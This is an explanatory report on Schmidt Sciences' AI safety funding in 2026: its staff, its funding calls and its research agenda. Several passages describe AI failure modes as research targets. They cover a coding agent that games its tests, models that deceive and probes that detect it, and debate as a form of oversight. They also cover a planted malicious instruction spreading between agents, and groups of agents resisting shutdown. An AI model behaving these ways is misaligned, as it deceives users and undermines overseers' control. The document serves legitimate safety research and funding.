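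## Belinsky's role and the AI Institute's safety funding in 2026

In February 2026 Belinsky was still a director in the AI Institute, but James Fox was running its AI safety programme. Schmidt Sciences' *Team*, a staff list from that month, lists Belinsky as Director; Mark Greaves as Executive Director, AI and Advanced Computing; and Fox as Senior Science Associate. According to Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox*, Fox led the programme, called AI Safety Science. He has a doctorate in computer science from Oxford, where he worked on technical AI safety, and was previously research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre.

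Schmidt Sciences does not say when Fox took over from Belinsky. Belinsky led the programme when Schmidt Sciences announced the first grants on 11 February 2025, so Fox took over at some point in the following year. He had probably done so by November 2025, because his biography uses the programme's original name, which Schmidt Sciences had begun to replace by then.

The rest of Belinsky's job does not seem to have changed. SCAI described his duties in April 2025 in the same words as his Schmidt Sciences biography did in November, so he probably had them while he led the safety programme. No later source gives him a different title. Greaves, who used to run AI research programmes for the US government, was still executive director in June 2026, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Mark Greaves*. Most likely, Greaves is responsible for AI as a whole and Fox for the safety programme, while Belinsky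 works on strategy, management and design across several programmes.

### The post of director

Two Schmidt Sciences job advertisements describe positions that report to the "Director of the AI Institute", though neither names the director. *Senior Program Scientist, AI and Advanced Computing Institute*, which was online in January 2026, offers $300,000 to $325,000 a year for a scientist who would manage three to five other scientists. *AI Institute Fellow in Residence* offers recent PhD graduates 12 to 18 months at the institute, half on their own research and half on its grantmaking. Schmidt Sciences planned to hire up to four fellows in 2026.

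The director mentioned in the advertisements is probably Belinsky, since SCAI and The Org give him titles that match the one advertised, and Greaves has a different title. But Schmidt Sciences itself calls Belinsky only a director in the institute. The advertisements might refer to Greaves, because the heads of Schmidt Sciences' climate and biosciences work have their field in their titles, as Greaves does and Belinsky does not.

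If they do mean Belinsky, the senior scientist would supply the technical knowledge that his training did not give him. Applicants needed an advanced degree focused on AI and at least ten years' experience in the field. The job included technical leadership across the institute.

The institute works in three areas. "AI for Science" is about using AI to speed up discovery. "Beneficial AI" covers the effects of AI on people and includes a programme on the labour market. "Science of AI" includes the safety programme and the AI2050 awards. By June 2026, Schmidt Sciences (2026) was calling the institute the AI and Advanced Computing Center in some job advertisements, so the wording of Belinsky's title may have changed too.

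### A new name for the safety programme

Schmidt Sciences appears to have renamed AI Safety Science rather than replaced it. The programme's web page now has a heading about trustworthy AI, but it still lists the original 27 projects and has kept its old address, which contains "safetyscience". Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan, Daniel Kang and Bo Li under "Science of Trustworthy AI", although they won their grants under the earlier name.

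Schmidt Sciences was still using the old name on 30 July 2025, when it joined the Alignment Project. By November, the new name appears in *Ryan Gajarawala*, its biography of Belinsky's colleague. Schmidt Sciences does not seem to have given a reason for the change.

### The Science of Trustworthy AI call

The renamed programme invited proposals from 18 February to 17 May 2026, according to Granted AI's funding listing, *Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for projects lasting one to three years. It said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier.

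These sums are much larger than before. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from a data institute at Ohio State University, mentions a $500,000 safety grant shared by three of the university's researchers, and $92,364 for a project on inference-time safety. A $5 million grant would be ten times the shared grant and half of the programme's entire first round. However, the call has no stated total, so Schmidt Sciences might make fewer grants rather than spend more.

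Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects one year at a time. According to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it usually sends the money as a gift, with a simple letter instead of a contract, and further payments depend on how well the team is meeting the goals in its proposal. This partly resembles the impact bonds Belinsky used to design, but the researchers get each year's money in advance, and the funder judges their progress without a formula or an independent evaluator. Universities may be unable to offer a researcher a three-year job on one year's money. Schmidt Sciences is willing to pay several years at once where the law or a university's rules require it.

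Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda for the call, compares the development of advanced AI to alchemy because companies add data and computing power and hope that good properties will emerge. The agenda is unsigned, but Fox, as the programme's lead, probably had more to do with its details than Belinsky did.

The agenda is mainly about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. This can happen because the training objective was badly chosen or because several different goals would satisfy it equally well. For example, a company might train a coding agent by rewarding it when its programs pass a set of tests. If the tests are thorough, an agent that has learned to write correct programs will earn the same reward as one that has learned to pass tests. They will behave differently only later, when a customer's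 tests have gaps and the second agent exploits them. The agenda's first aim is to explain such failures and forecast them before a system is in use.

The second aim is better measurement, along with methods that change what a model learns and not just what it writes. Schmidt Sciences wants tests with construct validity, meaning they measure the property they are supposed to measure, and predictive validity, meaning the results match what happens in real use. It lists proposals for new benchmarks without a credible case for validity as a common reason for rejection. This continues the main complaint of the SAFE-AI draft.

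Rare failures are especially hard to measure. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. With 10 million users each having one conversation a day, it would happen about ten times daily. Researchers therefore need ways to estimate the probability of failures that have never appeared in their tests.

The third aim is to keep control of AI systems that are better than their human supervisors at a given task. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Finding the factors of a huge number is hard, for example, but a computer can easily multiply them to check the answer. Many other tasks, such as devising an economic policy, are hard to check as well. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides. The theory is that it is easier to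 recognise a flaw somebody has pointed out than to find it alone. Schmidt Sciences wrote that most work on these methods had been theoretical and that it wanted experiments on when they fail. Debate might fail, for instance, if the more persuasive system often beats the more truthful one.

### Detecting deception from inside a model

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal computations to explain what it does. Schmidt Sciences left projects solely about interpretability out of the main call and set up a separate pilot for them. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, with a deadline of 26 May 2026, and said good results might lead to a much larger investment.

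The pilot is about deception, which Schmidt Sciences defines as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date is mistaken, not deceptive. A detector that only compares answers with the facts cannot distinguish such mistakes from deception.

A common tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train on a model's activations while it gives honest and dishonest answers. In its simplest form it calculates:

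*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b*

Here each *a* is one activation, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that dishonest answers get high scores. Schmidt Sciences called probing the best current method but wrote that no detector yet works for all kinds of deception.

Schmidt Sciences also required new tools to outperform methods that don't use a model's internal workings. If a person or another LLM can catch as many lies by reading the answers, a probe adds nothing. A tool must also be very accurate to be useful when lies are rare. If one answer in 100 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest answers, about five in six of its alarms will be false.

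The pilot also covers methods for making models more truthful, and Schmidt Sciences said it would welcome evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does this better than interpretability. Inviting such evidence was sensible, because interpretability researchers have little incentive to look for it.

Schmidt Sciences organised a related competition on lie detection with NDIF and Cadenza Labs. According to the announcement, *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition*, each "red team" would receive $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing to collect lies told by LLMs, plus $15,000 if the collection met the agreed specifications. Other teams then try to detect the deception without knowing in advance what form it takes. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* presents this blind design as a way to show whether the tools work in practice. A detector might otherwise do well only on the kinds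 of lie its makers had already seen.

### Many interacting agents

On 11 June 2026 Schmidt Sciences and several partners opened a third call, on the safety of large numbers of AI agents that belong to different people and companies. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists the partners as Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The group offered up to $10 million in total, a figure that does not show Schmidt Sciences' share. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* gives two funding tiers, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million, and a deadline of 9 August.

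The call addresses a problem that the SAFE-AI draft had already raised. A group of agents can be dangerous even if each one seems safe. Suppose an attacker plants a malicious instruction that an agent passes on in 10 per cent of its contacts with other agents. If each agent has eight contacts, an infected agent infects 0.8 others on average and the attack dies out. With 12 contacts it infects 1.2 others, and in the 20th round each original infection leads to about 38 new ones. The agents are identical in both cases, so testing a single agent would not reveal the difference.

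Schmidt Sciences' funding call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research into four parts: realistic test environments, the science of how groups of agents behave, the infrastructure agents use to identify and trust one another, and ways to monitor and control them. The test environments come first because researchers need them to compare results in the other three. The call excludes solutions that depend on one overseer controlling every agent, because a company can switch off its own agents but not its competitors'.

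Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have announced awards from any of the three calls. It had promised decisions on the first two by summer 2026. On 23 November, its home page listed news from October of 28 new AI2050 fellows and $10 million for AI research in the humanities, but no news of safety grants.

### How the exclusions changed

By 2026 the programme had dropped or narrowed most of the five exclusions in the SAFE-AI draft.

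| Exclusion in 2024 | Position in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Out of scope only if it has no link to the basic science of robustness | Mostly dropped |
| Socio-technical research | Policy and governance still out of scope; ethics not mentioned | Partly kept |
| Conventional formal verification | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| New methods for improving safety | Part of the second aim, except for safeguards such as filters | Dropped, with an exception |
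| Catastrophic risk | Out of scope only for certain tests of dangerous capabilities | Mostly dropped |

Schmidt Sciences' clearest reversal is on safety methods. It had expected these to matter more in later stages of the programme, so the change fits its original plan. It still will not fund filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself.

Red-teaming is now part of several areas of the institute's work. The main agenda includes questions about which red-team methods give informative results, and the funding call on agents covers ways to find new failures at scale in groups of agents.

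Schmidt Sciences excludes governance research in its agenda, but its answers to applicants give the narrower example of research that advocates particular policies or laws. A purely descriptive study of regulation would probably still be ineligible. The position on ethics is less clear, because the agenda includes the question of how a model should act when people disagree about values.

Formal verification appears in neither the questions nor the exclusions. Schmidt Sciences does ask what a weaker supervisor can reliably verify about a stronger system, including limits on the worst case, and a mathematical proof could be one answer. One of the first 27 projects is called "Formal Verification of Software", so the old exclusion of formal verification was not absolute.

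The biggest change is on catastrophic risk. In 2024 Schmidt Sciences excluded research on AI systems that acquire resources, but in its 2026 call on agents it asks for tests of whether groups of agents acquire resources or work together to resist being shut down. Its main agenda now excludes tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and of AI systems that copy themselves and adapt, if the work requires security clearance or direct access to dangerous materials. A test of biological knowledge that requires neither therefore seems eligible if it is clearly linked to a safety question. The list of exclusions no longer includes cyber-security capabilities.
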